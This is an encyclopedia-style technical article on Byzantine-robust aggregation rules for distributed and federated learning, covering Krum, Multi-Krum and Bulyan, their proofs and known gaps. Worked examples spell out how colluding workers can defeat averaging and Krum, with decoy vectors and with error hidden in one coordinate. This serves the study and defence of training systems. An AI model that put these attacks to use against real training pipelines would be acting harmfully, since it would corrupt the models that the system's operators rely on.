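# Byzantine-robust aggregation rules for federated and distributed learning

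## Distributed training with Byzantine workers, and why averaging fails

Byzantine-robust aggregation is a group of methods for training one machine-learning model on many machines when some machines may send wrong or malicious results. Usually, a central server holds the model, while worker machines hold the data and do most of the computing. Each worker proposes a change to the model, and the server combines the proposals using a function called the aggregation rule. The standard rule is to average the proposals, but a single bad worker can move the average to any value. Robust rules replace the average with an estimate that a minority of workers cannot move far. Many of these rules come from robust statistics, which studies estimates that remain reliable despite outliers.

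### One round of training

A model is a list of d numbers, its parameters, written θ. Training lowers a loss Q(θ), which measures how badly the model does on the data. The gradient ∇Q(θ) is the vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a step against the gradient lowers it. Computing the gradient over all the data is slow, and each worker therefore estimates it from a small random sample. The estimate is a stochastic gradient, and the method built on it is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the distributed version, with n workers, as a series of synchronous rounds:

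1. The server broadcasts the current parameters θₜ to all workers.
2. Each worker i draws a sample from its data, computes a stochastic gradient gᵢ at θₜ and sends it to the server.
3. The server applies the aggregation rule F and takes a step of size γ, the learning rate: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ · F(g₁, …, gₙ).

With the average as F, this is ordinary distributed SGD.

Federated learning changes the second step. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated averaging to train on data that stays on people's phones, where sending updates limits training far more than computing them does. In each round, the server picks a random fraction of the clients (the federated word for workers). Each chosen client starts from the broadcast model, runs several steps of SGD on its own data, and returns the resulting model. The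 server averages these models, weighting each client by its number of training samples. A client can equally well send only the change it made, since the server knows the starting point. If every client takes a single step on its whole dataset, the method reduces to averaging gradients. With more local steps, federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronous SGD in the paper's experiments.

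An aggregation rule can take as input either gradients or the changes clients make to the model over many local steps. Taking many local steps gives honest clients more time to drift apart when their data differ. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that "send corrupted updates" among the practical problems outside the scope of their work, and did not try to defend the average against them.

### What a Byzantine worker may do

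The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). In the paper, generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a common plan by messenger, but some of them are traitors who "may do anything they wish". The nationality has no technical meaning. Lamport later wrote that he wanted one that would offend nobody, and that he gave up his first choice, Albanian, at Jack Goldberg's suggestion.

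The generals' problem is hard largely because a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. With unsigned messages, the loyal generals can reach agreement only if they make up more than two thirds of the total. A trusted server removes this difficulty because every worker reports to the same recipient, but the server must still combine the reports so that a few traitors cannot produce a bad plan. For this step, Lamport and colleagues suggested a robust method such as a majority vote. They noted that a few traitors can swing a vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision is clearly bad. Similarly, the damage a minority of workers can do to a good aggregation rule depends on how widely the honest gradients spread.

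In distributed learning, f of the n workers are Byzantine and the other n − f are honest, meaning they follow the protocol. The Byzantine fraction is δ = f/n. The server does not know which workers are Byzantine, and a Byzantine worker may send any vector. Blanchard and colleagues also let the Byzantine workers coordinate and give them full knowledge of the system, including the aggregation rule and the vectors the honest workers send. Few real attackers would see that much, but the assumption covers the worst case, so a guarantee proved under it also holds against weaker attackers.

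Another assumption, which is easier to overlook, is that the server is honest. According to *Genuinely distributed Byzantine machine learning*, by El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, the earlier methods for tolerating Byzantine workers all depend on it. Without a trusted server, the full Byzantine generals' problem returns. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) replaces the single server with several copies. It requires at least 3f + 1 copies to tolerate f bad ones, while 2f + 1 workers are enough to tolerate f bad workers.

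The other assumption is that the same workers stay bad throughout training. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) point out in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* that this excludes machines that malfunction now and then, and attacks that last a limited time. Their method nearly matches the convergence rate of the fixed case if the set of bad workers changes on the order of √T times in T rounds. The assumption also fits federated averaging poorly, because the server samples different clients each round. If 20% of a large population is Byzantine and the server draws ten clients at random each round, at least half of the ten are Byzantine in about 3% of rounds.

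### Crashes, noise and poisoned data

The conference paper *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network asynchrony and biases in local datasets among the causes of failure, along with deliberate attacks. The Byzantine model covers all of these because it assumes nothing about the vector a bad worker sends, though several of the milder faults don't require such a general model.

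When a worker crashes and sends nothing, the server can detect the missing vector and replace it with zero, as Blanchard and colleagues do. Under averaging, f crashed workers then scale the step by (n − f)/n, and the remaining workers determine its direction. Random noise is also fairly harmless. The errors in honest stochastic gradients are independent and have mean zero, so they tend to cancel. A faulty machine that adds more noise of this kind slows training but does not bias its direction. A Byzantine vector, however, can depend on what the honest workers send, and its error need not cancel.

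Data poisoning is harder to distinguish from Byzantine behavior. A poisoned worker runs the protocol correctly on corrupted data, so it can send only gradients of some dataset. Terminology varies, and the primer *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2023) counts nodes with corrupt data as Byzantine too. Poisoned workers are a special case of Byzantine workers, and critics of the Byzantine model have argued that this is the realistic case, so defending against arbitrary vectors is wasted effort.

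Two papers answer this well. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that an attacker can turn any gradient attack that converges into a poisoned dataset that does equal harm. The proof covers convex losses in personalized federated learning, where each user keeps their own model alongside the shared one, and it requires that a user with enough honest data can always recover the model they prefer. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) compared the best achievable training error under the two threats. For a class of smooth losses, f poisoned workers already force an error proportional to f/n times the gradient dissimilarity, a measure of how far the honest workers' true gradients differ from their average. A robust version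 of SGD reaches an error of the same order against fully Byzantine workers, so defending against the stronger threat adds little or nothing to the training error.

The two threats can affect performance on unseen data differently. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) studied how much the trained model's loss can change when one honest training sample changes, a quantity that bounds the gap between performance on training data and on new data. For convex losses and one near-optimal aggregation rule, poisoning adds a term of order f/(n − f) to this quantity, while Byzantine workers can add a term of order √(f/(n − 2f)) when they make up at least a third of the total. As f approaches n/2, the poisoning term approaches 1 and the Byzantine term grows without limit.

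In the proof, the difference arises because Byzantine workers can adapt during training. They watch the honest traffic and send values that push the model in one direction. When they detect that a single honest sample has changed, they switch to extremely large values, which the rule discards, and the model ends up far from where it otherwise would have. A poisoned worker cannot do this because its dataset is fixed before training starts.

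### The statistical terms

Most guarantees for aggregation rules assume that the honest workers' data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every honest worker draws its samples independently from the same distribution. The honest gradients are then independent, unbiased estimates of one true gradient. This assumption is natural in a data centre where an engineer assigns data to workers at random, but not on phones, where each dataset reflects one person's habits. Differences between clients' data weaken nearly every guarantee.

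Bounded variance means that there is a finite σ² such that, at every θ, the expected squared distance between an honest stochastic gradient and the true gradient is at most σ². This distance includes all d coordinates, whereas Blanchard and colleagues write σ² for the variance of a single coordinate, so their total is dσ². The total can be large even when each coordinate varies little. One of the small image classifiers in McMahan and colleagues' experiments has 1,663,370 parameters. If each coordinate of its gradient had a standard deviation of only 0.01, a typical honest gradient would lie about 12.9 away from the true one, and a bad vector at that distance would be hard to detect by distance alone. Averaging over b data points reduces this spread by dividing the variance by b.

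The breakdown point of a rule is the largest fraction of Byzantine workers at which its error stays bounded, however extreme their vectors are. Davies and Gather (2005) trace the notion to work by Hampel in 1968 and 1971. The median of seven numbers tolerates three bad values, because the fourth-smallest number still lies within the range of the honest ones. A bounded error can still be large, so a high breakdown point is only a minimum requirement.

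### Seven numbers and two bad workers

A small example lets us compare rules by hand. The model has one parameter, so each gradient is a single number, and there are seven workers. Five are honest and send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6. Two are Byzantine and both send 10. The server is trying to estimate the honest mean, which is 1.14, but the average of all seven numbers is 3.67. The error of 2.53 is more than eight times the standard deviation of the honest values, which is about 0.30.

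Sending 10 is not even a clever choice. If the two bad workers each send −6.84 instead, the average becomes −1.14, and the server takes a step of the right length in exactly the wrong direction. In fact one bad worker is enough to produce any output, and changing the weights in the average does not help, as Blanchard and colleagues showed. Take any rule of the form F = λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ in which no weight is zero, let U be any vector, and let worker n be Byzantine. The proof takes two lines:

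Worker n sends gₙ = (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

Then λₙgₙ = U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁, and hence F = U.

The breakdown point of every such rule is therefore zero. This also holds for the weighted average in federated averaging, where a client with a small weight only has to send a vector with a larger norm. Setting λₙ to zero would stop the attack, but the server would need to know which worker is Byzantine. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019), an overview of the field, concludes that a single Byzantine node can force SGD to converge to any model.

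Keeping the other workers' vectors secret does little to protect the average, even though the attack uses them. An attacker who knows only the number of workers, n, can send nU, which makes the average U plus one nth of the sum of the other vectors. That extra term hardly matters if U is large.

### Why the most central vector is not safe either

A natural fix is for the server to select the received vector with the smallest total squared distance to the others, instead of averaging them all. This works against a single outlier. In the seven-number example, it also works against two Byzantine workers as long as both send 10, because the rule picks 1.6, which is at least an honest worker's value.

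It fails when the two bad workers divide the labour. For any vector u, with m the average of all n received vectors,

Σᵢ ‖u − gᵢ‖² = n‖u − m‖² + Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − m‖².

The last sum does not depend on u, so the rule picks the received vector nearest to the average, which an attacker can move. A lone attacker who sends a distant vector pulls the average only one nth of the way towards that vector, which remains the farthest from the average. Two attackers can work together: one sends a vector that moves the average to a chosen point, and the other sends that point, which the rule then selects.

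If the attackers want the server to output 10, the decoy sends 54.3 and its partner sends 10. The seven numbers then average 10, exactly the partner's value. The partner's total squared distance to the others is about 2,355, while the best honest value, 1.6, has about 2,849, so the server selects 10. The same method works for any target, however far it is from the honest values.

Scoring each vector by its distances to all the others is vulnerable because even absurd vectors affect every score. Blanchard and colleagues therefore proposed Krum, which scores each vector only by its distances to its nearest neighbours.

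### Why honest workers must be a majority

No aggregation rule works without an honest majority. Suppose half the workers send a vector a and the other half send b. The correct output is a if the first half is honest and b if the second half is. The server receives the same vectors in both cases and has to return the same output, so in at least one case it is wrong by at least half the distance between a and b. An attacker who controls one half can make that distance as large as he likes. If he controls f > n/2 of the n workers, he needs only n − f of them to imitate an honest group sending a different vector, and the same argument applies. Boudou and colleagues therefore assume f < n/2 throughout, and cite Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, for the impossibility result when f ≥ n/2.

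An honest majority also helps little unless its members send similar values. In the example, the five honest values lie within 0.9 of each other, and only that closeness identifies them as honest. If honest clients hold very different data, the server cannot reliably tell an unusual client from a hostile one. Some rules require more than a bare majority even with i.i.d. data. Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, so at most two of seven workers can be Byzantine.

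## Krum and Multi-Krum: choosing the updates closest to their neighbours

Krum returns the vector, among those the server receives, whose nearest neighbours lie closest to it. A vector far from all the others has almost no influence, because it is not a near neighbour of any honest vector. Blanchard and colleagues named the rule after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire, and they argue that it was the first aggregation rule for distributed SGD with a proof of Byzantine resilience. Multi-Krum averages several of the best vectors by this measure. It is more popular than Krum in practice, but researchers disagree about who first proved it robust.

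### How Krum scores a vector

The server must first choose f, the number of Byzantine workers it wants to tolerate. It then takes three steps:

1. For each vector gᵢ, compute the squared distance to each of the other n − 1 vectors.
2. Add up the n − f − 2 smallest of these squared distances. The sum is the score of gᵢ.
3. Return the vector with the lowest score. In a tie, return the one from the worker with the smallest identifier.

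In symbols, s(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 vectors gⱼ nearest to gᵢ.

Blanchard and colleagues describe the score as combining two simpler ideas. Picking the most central vector takes little computation, but two colluding workers can defeat it. Searching every group of n − f vectors for the one with the smallest diameter is more robust, but 25 workers with f = 5 give 53,130 groups, and the number grows exponentially. Krum looks for one tight group around each vector, so it compares only n groups.

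Computing the distances takes on the order of n²d operations, and sorting them adds about n² log n, which is negligible when d is in the millions. Averaging needs only about nd operations. With 25 workers there are 300 distinct pairs, so Krum processes about 12 times as many coordinates as averaging.

In the seven-number example, n = 7 and f = 2, so each score uses three neighbours. The last column shows the scores with four neighbours.

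| Value sent | Score with three neighbours | Score with four neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 1.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 1.3 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 1.6 | 0.70 | 1.51 |
| 10 (both) | 146.25 | 225.46 |

The three values nearest to 1.0 are 1.1, 0.7 and 1.3, so its score is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.19. This is the lowest score, so Krum returns 1.0, which differs from the honest mean of 1.14 by 0.14. The decoy attack also fails. If the bad workers send 54.3 and 10, the 10 scores about 225, so Krum still returns 1.0.

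The attackers do better by staying close to the honest values. Suppose both send 1.7. The score of 1.6, now their near neighbour, falls from 0.70 to 0.11, below their own scores of 0.17. Krum now returns 1.6, the most extreme honest value, and the error rises to 0.46. The attackers can therefore influence which honest worker's value Krum selects.

Later papers often count one more neighbour but still call the rule Krum. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) defines Krum using the n − f nearest vectors, but these include the vector itself, at distance zero, which leaves n − f − 1 others. In the example, this version returns 1.1. It also tolerates more Byzantine workers. With n = 2f + 1, the original score counts only f − 1 neighbours, so f identical Byzantine vectors all score zero, however far they are from the honest ones. With the extra neighbour, each Byzantine vector's score includes its distance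 to at least one honest vector, and *Fixing by Mixing* proves a robustness bound for every f < n/2.

Blanchard and colleagues left open whether their own requirement, n > 2f + 2, is tight. The difference matters mainly for small groups of workers. *Brief Announcement*, by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, points out that as n grows, the original version also tolerates nearly half the workers being Byzantine.

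### (α, f)-Byzantine resilience

To state what a good rule must achieve, Blanchard and colleagues defined a property called (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. Let G be an honest stochastic gradient with mean ∇Q, and assume i.i.d. data. A rule F has the property, for an angle 0 ≤ α < π/2, if it meets two conditions for any f Byzantine vectors, including vectors that depend on the honest ones:

- (i) ⟨E F, ∇Q⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖∇Q‖² > 0.
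- (ii) For r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of moments of ‖G‖ whose orders add up to r.

Condition (i) ensures that the rule's expected output has a positive inner product with the true gradient, so a small enough step against the output lowers the loss on average. A rule meets this condition whenever its expected output lies within some distance ρ < ‖∇Q‖ of the true gradient, with sin α = ρ/‖∇Q‖.

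Condition (ii) limits the size of the output. Without it, a rule could be correct on average and still return enormous vectors that cancel over many rounds. Because each step has a finite length, one such vector could move the model a long way. The standard convergence proof for SGD controls this risk by bounding the honest gradient's moments up to the fourth, and condition (ii) lets the same proof work for F.

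### The theorem and its limit on noise

In this theorem, σ is per coordinate, so the total noise is √d·σ. Suppose the honest gradients are i.i.d., n > 2f + 2, and

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖∇Q‖,

where η(n, f)² = 2 · [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ].

Then Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, with sin α = η(n, f) · √d · σ / ‖∇Q‖.

The noise condition is strict. For n = 25 and f = 5, the fraction is 565/13, or about 43.5, which gives η² ≈ 126.9 and η ≈ 11.3. The total noise of one worker's gradient must stay below about 9% of the gradient's norm. If the noise starts out as large as the gradient, the batch must be about 127 times larger to meet this limit.

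If the Byzantine fraction stays the same, adding workers makes the condition harder to meet, even though more honest workers should make the gradient easier to estimate. With 100 workers and f = 20, η is about 36, and the noise limit falls below 3%. This is partly because Krum returns a single worker's vector, so extra workers don't average out its noise. The proof also makes the bound looser by adding up an error bound for every worker that Krum might select. Even with f = 0 and 25 workers, the formula gives η ≈ 7.1. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller factor is possible.

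The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the seven-number example, η is about 7.3, so the condition limits the noise to about 14% of the gradient. The honest values have a standard deviation of about 26% of their mean, so the theorem doesn't apply. Krum's output was still close when both bad workers sent 10.

### Why a selected Byzantine vector must be close

When Krum returns an honest vector, its error is ordinary gradient noise. The proof is harder when Krum returns a Byzantine vector B. It uses the fact that Krum selects the vector with the lowest score, so B's score is no higher than that of any honest vector gᵢ. The squared distances from B to its honest neighbours therefore add up to at most the score of gᵢ.

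Krum's choice of n − f − 2 neighbours prevents distant Byzantine neighbours from making that score large. Of the n − 1 other vectors, the score of gᵢ leaves out the f + 1 farthest. At most f of these are Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and it is at least as far from gᵢ as every neighbour that the score counts. Each distance from gᵢ to a Byzantine neighbour is therefore at most a distance between two honest vectors.

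Two independent honest gradients have an expected squared distance of 2dσ². Substituting this into the bounds and summing over the gradients Krum might select gives ‖E F − ∇Q‖ ≤ η(n, f) · √d · σ, which is condition (i). A similar comparison bounds the moments for condition (ii).

One step in the published proof assumes, without justification, that the average of the winner's honest neighbours has mean ∇Q. Each honest gradient has that mean, but the average may not, because the neighbours are a selected subset and attackers can influence the selection. Bounding the distance from this average to ∇Q separately repairs the proof but changes the constant, so the exact value of η is less reliable than the form of the result.

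The version with one more neighbour needs a different argument, because its score leaves out only f vectors, which may all be Byzantine. *Fixing by Mixing* compares the n − f nearest vectors with the n − f honest ones. The sum over the nearest vectors cannot exceed the sum over any other group of the same size, so the distances between honest vectors again bound every honest vector's score.

### What "converges" means

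Blanchard and colleagues also proved that SGD with Krum drives the gradient ∇Q(θₜ) to zero with probability one. Their proof requires the loss to be non-negative and three times differentiable. The learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, and the honest gradients' moments up to the fourth must not grow too fast. Far from the origin, the gradient must point roughly outwards, so that each step moves the model back inwards.

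Another premise is that the noise condition holds at every θ with the same α. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the noise would have to be zero there too. But stochastic gradients usually stay noisy there, because the gradients of individual samples still point in different directions. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, call this assumption vanishing variance and list it among those that often fail in practice.

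Blanchard and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee that allows for persistent noise. Training reaches a region where ‖∇Q‖ ≤ η · √d · σ, and there the Byzantine workers can use the noise to bias the server's choice. This region can be large. For the image classifier from the previous section, which has a typical noise of 12.9, it includes every point where the gradient norm is below about 145 when there are 25 workers and f = 5.

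Even where the gradient is exactly zero, the model may be poor, because the point can be a saddle point or a poor local minimum. The theorem does not rule out attackers influencing which stationary point training reaches. In high dimensions, a vector can also pass Krum's distance test with most of its error in one coordinate, a weakness that led to Bulyan.

### Multi-Krum

Krum has n workers compute gradients but keeps only one gradient. The other n − 1 help determine which gradient is selected, but they do not reduce its noise. The reason for Multi-Krum is that averaging m independent honest gradients would divide the variance by m.

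In m-Krum, as defined in the 2017 preprint by Blanchard and colleagues, the server selects a vector with Krum, removes it from the list, repeats this until it has m vectors, and averages them. This requires n − m > 2f + 2, so with 25 workers and f = 5, m can be at most 12. The preprint sketches a proof for large n by applying the Krum theorem at each iteration. However, removing a vector because of its position changes the distribution of those that remain, which the sketch does not account for.

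The preprint also mentions a version that needs less computation. It scores all the vectors once and averages the m with the lowest scores. Later work generally calls this version Multi-Krum. Blanchard and colleagues left the proof of its resilience open.

In the seven-number example, where both bad workers send 10 and each score uses three neighbours, Multi-Krum with m = 3 selects 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. Their average is 1.133, much closer to the honest mean of 1.14 than Krum's 1.0. With m = 5, Multi-Krum selects the five honest values.

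Averaging does not always help, though, because a small m can let a tight Byzantine cluster dominate the result. If both attackers send 1.7, the three best scores belong to 1.6 and the two copies of 1.7, and Multi-Krum returns 1.67, which is slightly worse than Krum's 1.6. With m = 5 it returns 1.42, because 1.0 and 1.1 enter the average too.

*AggregaThor* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) puts Multi-Krum's slowdown relative to averaging at √(m/n) when no worker is Byzantine. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) gives m/n for a related rule. The two figures are compatible if √(m/n) is a ratio of errors after equally many steps and m/n is a ratio of the steps needed to reach the same error. In that case, a rule that uses one gradient out of 25 needs about 25 times as many steps as averaging once noise is the main obstacle.

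### The experiments of 2017 and 2019

Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum on two small datasets, the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST and the 4,601 emails of spambase. In the main comparison, honest workers used batches of only three samples. Krum's error was clearly higher than that of averaging when there were no Byzantine workers, but lower when 33% of the workers were Byzantine. They also measured the error at round 500 for different batch sizes and, in a separate experiment, ran Multi-Krum with m = n − f.

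The conference reviewers raised good objections to these tests. One pointed out that 500 rounds with batches of 100 cover only 50,000 samples, less than one pass through MNIST, so the results come from an early stage of training. The same reviewer asked how the server would know f well enough to set m = n − f, and wanted to see other values of m. Another kept a negative vote because Krum lowered accuracy so much without an attack and seemed to help only when a third of the workers were Byzantine. Multi-Krum reduces this loss, but the objection to Krum itself is fair.

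AggregaThor put Multi-Krum into a working system built on Google's TensorFlow. TensorFlow let any machine in the cluster run operations on any other, so a Byzantine worker could have overwritten the model regardless of the aggregation rule. Damaskinos and colleagues had to patch TensorFlow to prevent this.

In their main test, Damaskinos and colleagues trained a network with 1.75 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images. They used one server and 19 workers with f = 4, so Multi-Krum averaged 13 vectors per round. With no attack, ordinary TensorFlow reached half its final accuracy in 3 minutes and 9 seconds, and Multi-Krum took 19% longer. They attribute the delay to computation, since even a median-based rule needed no more updates than averaging at the same batch size of 250. Aggregation took 27% of Multi-Krum's running time.

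When one worker sent corrupted data, ordinary TensorFlow diverged, while AggregaThor trained almost as well as in a clean run. In another test, the researchers set f to 8, the maximum for 19 workers, and sent gradients over a fast network protocol that does not resend lost packets. With 10% of packets dropped, AggregaThor reached 30% accuracy more than six times faster than TensorFlow did over its reliable protocol.

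These faults are mild compared with a coordinated attack. For attackers who craft plausible vectors, Damaskinos and colleagues only estimated the computation needed, at about 10²⁰ operations per step with 100 workers and a billion parameters. That estimate assumes the attacker must solve a regression problem almost exactly, which may not be necessary. The two attackers who sent 1.7, for example, needed only a rough idea of the honest values.

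### Who proved Multi-Krum robust?

In *Byzantine Machine Learning: MultiKrum and an Optimal Notion of Robustness*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) claim to give the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, and say that it had no theoretical guarantee before. Two earlier papers contain analyses that count against this claim, although they prove different things.

The AggregaThor paper takes up Multi-Krum, whose resilience Blanchard and colleagues had left open. It claims that Multi-Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient for every m ≤ n − f − 2, under the same premises as the Krum theorem, and its technical supplement, *Supplementary proofs*, states that this closes the problem. The paper argues that each selected vector lies, on average, in a cone around the true gradient. Because this cone is convex, the average of the selected vectors also lies in it, on average.

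The written proof for Multi-Krum has a gap. It applies the Krum proof to the worst-scored of the m selected vectors and assumes that this vector scores no worse than any honest one. That holds for Krum's single winner but can fail for the vector ranked m-th. The argument can be repaired with a larger constant, because there are more than m honest vectors and so at least one of them scores no better than the m-th. The lemma's stated constant is also unreliable, since the lemma divides by m where its proof divides by n − 2f − 2. For n = 25, f = 5 and m = 18, the lemma gives η ≈ 10.1, while the proof gives 11.3, the same as for Krum.

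Farhadkhani and colleagues proved a property that does not involve probability. A rule is (f, λ)-resilient averaging if, for every set S of n − f input vectors, its output is at most λ times the diameter of S away from the average of S. The diameter is the largest distance between two vectors in S. The honest workers' vectors form one such set, so the bound holds for them without assuming i.i.d. data or limited noise. An appendix covers a modified Multi-Krum that counts n − f − 1 neighbours. For the modified Krum, the paper gives λ = 1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f)).

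The same coefficient works for any m up to n − f, by a short argument. Let D be the diameter of S:

1. Each selected vector scores no worse than some member of S, whose score is at most (n − f)D².
2. Counting itself, the selected vector has at least n − 2f members of S among its n − f nearest vectors.
3. At least one of these therefore lies within √((n − f)/(n − 2f)) · D of it, and that member is at most D from the average of S.
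4. The bound holds for each selected vector, so it also holds for their average.

Bareilles and colleagues analyse the same modified rule. They say it is identical to the 2017 definition, but the original counts one neighbour fewer, a difference that changed Krum's output from 1.0 to 1.1 in the example. They measure robustness by the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the honest vectors, instead of their diameter, and call a rule robust if this ratio, the robustness coefficient κ, is finite.

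A bound on the diameter implies a finite κ. Two vectors at distance D contribute at least D²/2 to the sum of squared distances from the average, so D² is at most 2(n − f) times the variance, and κ is at most 2(n − f)λ². Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore established robustness in this sense four years earlier, and the claim to the first proof does not hold as stated.

The new bound is much tighter, however. For n = 25, f = 5 and m = 20, Bareilles and colleagues prove a bound on κ of about 4.4, while the conversion from the diameter gives 186. Their bound also does not grow with the number of workers when the Byzantine and selected fractions stay fixed. It gives some guidance on choosing m, because when few workers are Byzantine, it stays at Krum's level until m reaches about 17% of n, then falls to its minimum at m = n − f.

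## Bulyan and the error that can hide in one coordinate

Krum compares gradients by distance, which does not show where they differ. Two gradients that differ slightly in every coordinate can be as far apart as two that differ enormously in one coordinate and hardly at all in the others. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) designed an attack that exploits this ambiguity and proposed a rule called Bulyan to stop it.

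### How much error fits in one coordinate

Suppose honest gradients vary independently in each of d coordinates, with standard deviation s. The squared distance between two honest gradients is then about 2ds². A Byzantine worker sends the average of the honest gradients with an error γ added to one coordinate. Because this vector has almost none of the usual noise, its squared distance from an honest gradient is only about ds² + γ². The error can therefore reach √d·s before the vector is farther from the honest gradients than they are from each other. For the image classifier with a typical noise of 12.9, this limit is about 1,290 standard deviations of the attacked coordinate.

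Colluding workers can hide more. If all f of them send the same vector, they are each other's nearest neighbours, at distance zero. With n = 2f + 3, the fewest workers Krum allows, each score adds up f + 1 squared distances:

- For a Byzantine vector, f − 1 of these are zero and two are to honest gradients, so its score is about 2(ds² + γ²).
- For an honest gradient, all f + 1 are to other honest gradients, so its score is about 2(f + 1)ds².

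Krum selects the Byzantine vector as long as γ < √f·√d·s. With 27 attackers among 57 workers, collusion multiplies the hidden error by about 5.2. El Mhamdi and colleagues find the same dependence on f and d. In their attack, the Byzantine workers wait for the honest gradients, average them, and search for the largest γ that the rule still accepts. If they couldn't see the other workers' vectors, they could estimate the gradient from a large sample of their own.

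Measuring distance by the largest difference in any single coordinate limits the error in each coordinate, but attackers can still shift every coordinate by nearly that limit.

*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves a related result for attackers who can corrupt different workers in different coordinates. Every received vector may then contain a corrupted value, so no rule that returns one of these vectors is safe.

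### Why this does not contradict Krum's theorem

Krum's convergence theorem doesn't specify which zero-gradient point training reaches. Attackers can push one parameter far from its normal range and so move the model to a region where even honest gradients lead to a poor solution. The theorem covers error hidden in one coordinate because its noise condition bounds the error over the whole vector, however that error is distributed. While the condition holds, the expected step still lowers the loss.

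It is less clear that the published attack exploits this gap. For 57 workers and f = 27, Krum's constant η is about 209, so the theorem applies only if an honest gradient's total noise is below 0.5% of the true gradient's norm. The experiment's batches of 83 images are unlikely to keep the noise that low. El Mhamdi and colleagues report test accuracy rather than gradient norms, so the damaged models may not have converged. The attack is a problem for Krum either way, but the experiment doesn't show that it works under the theorem's assumptions.

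Damaskinos and colleagues define an aggregation rule as weakly Byzantine-resilient if training with it converges to a point with zero gradient. Strong resilience also requires each coordinate of the output to lie within about 1/√d of the same coordinate in some honest gradient. Bulyan is claimed to have strong resilience.

### Bulyan's two phases

Bulyan is another name for Julian, count of Ceuta, a Byzantine general who betrayed the empire. The rule uses an existing aggregation rule, such as Krum, as its base:

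1. Apply the base rule to the received vectors, and move the vector nearest to its output into a selected set. Repeat with the remaining vectors until the set contains θ = n − 2f vectors.
2. In each coordinate, find the median of the θ selected values and average the β = θ − 2f values nearest to it.

With seven workers and f = 1, θ is 5 and β is 3. Suppose the five vectors selected in the first phase have the values 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 10 in one coordinate. The median is 1.1, the three values nearest to it are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and their mean is about 1.13. Because the second phase treats each coordinate separately, it can discard one absurd value and still use the vector's other values.

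Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so slightly less than a quarter of the workers can be Byzantine. The selected set then has at least 2f + 3 members, and most of them are honest even if every Byzantine vector is selected. Bulyan cannot be used in the seven-number example, because two Byzantine workers would require at least 11 workers. With Krum as its base, the computation is still of order n²d, because the server can calculate the distances once and reuse them.

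### Testing the proof

El Mhamdi and colleagues claim that in every coordinate, the expected difference between Bulyan's output and any honest gradient is of order σ/√d, where σ is the noise of the whole vector. If the noise is spread evenly, with s in each coordinate, then σ = √d·s, and Bulyan reduces the possible error in a coordinate from about √d·s to about s, an improvement by a factor of √d. Their abstract suggests a factor of d because it contrasts σ/√d with the √d margin under earlier rules, although the two figures use different units.

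According to the proof, every value in the final average lies between two honest values. This can be false because the β values nearest the median may all lie on one side of it. Suppose the selected set contains the honest values 0.7, 1.0, 1.6 and 1.7 and the Byzantine value 2.1. The median is 1.6, the three values nearest to it are 1.6, 1.7 and 2.1, and Bulyan returns their average, 1.8, which is higher than every honest value.

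A weaker bound survives:

1. The second phase leaves out 2f values. If a Byzantine value enters the average, at most f − 1 of those left out are Byzantine, so some honest value lies at least as far from the median.
2. The median lies within the range of the honest values.
3. Every averaged value is therefore at most three times as far from the true gradient's coordinate as the farthest honest value is.

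In expectation, the error in a coordinate is at most 3√(n − f) times the standard deviation of an honest gradient in that coordinate.

This bound depends on the noise in each coordinate, whereas the published proof bounds the noise of the whole vector and divides by √d. That division is valid only if the noise is spread evenly, and an attacker would choose a coordinate with more than its share. If one coordinate of the image classifier carries 1% of the total variance, its standard deviation is σ/10, about 129 times σ/√d.

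Bulyan prevents attackers from concentrating their error in one coordinate, but they can still spread it over many. Even when noise is spread evenly across coordinates, errors of σ/√d in each of the d coordinates combine into a vector of length σ. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) uses small biases that build up over many rounds.

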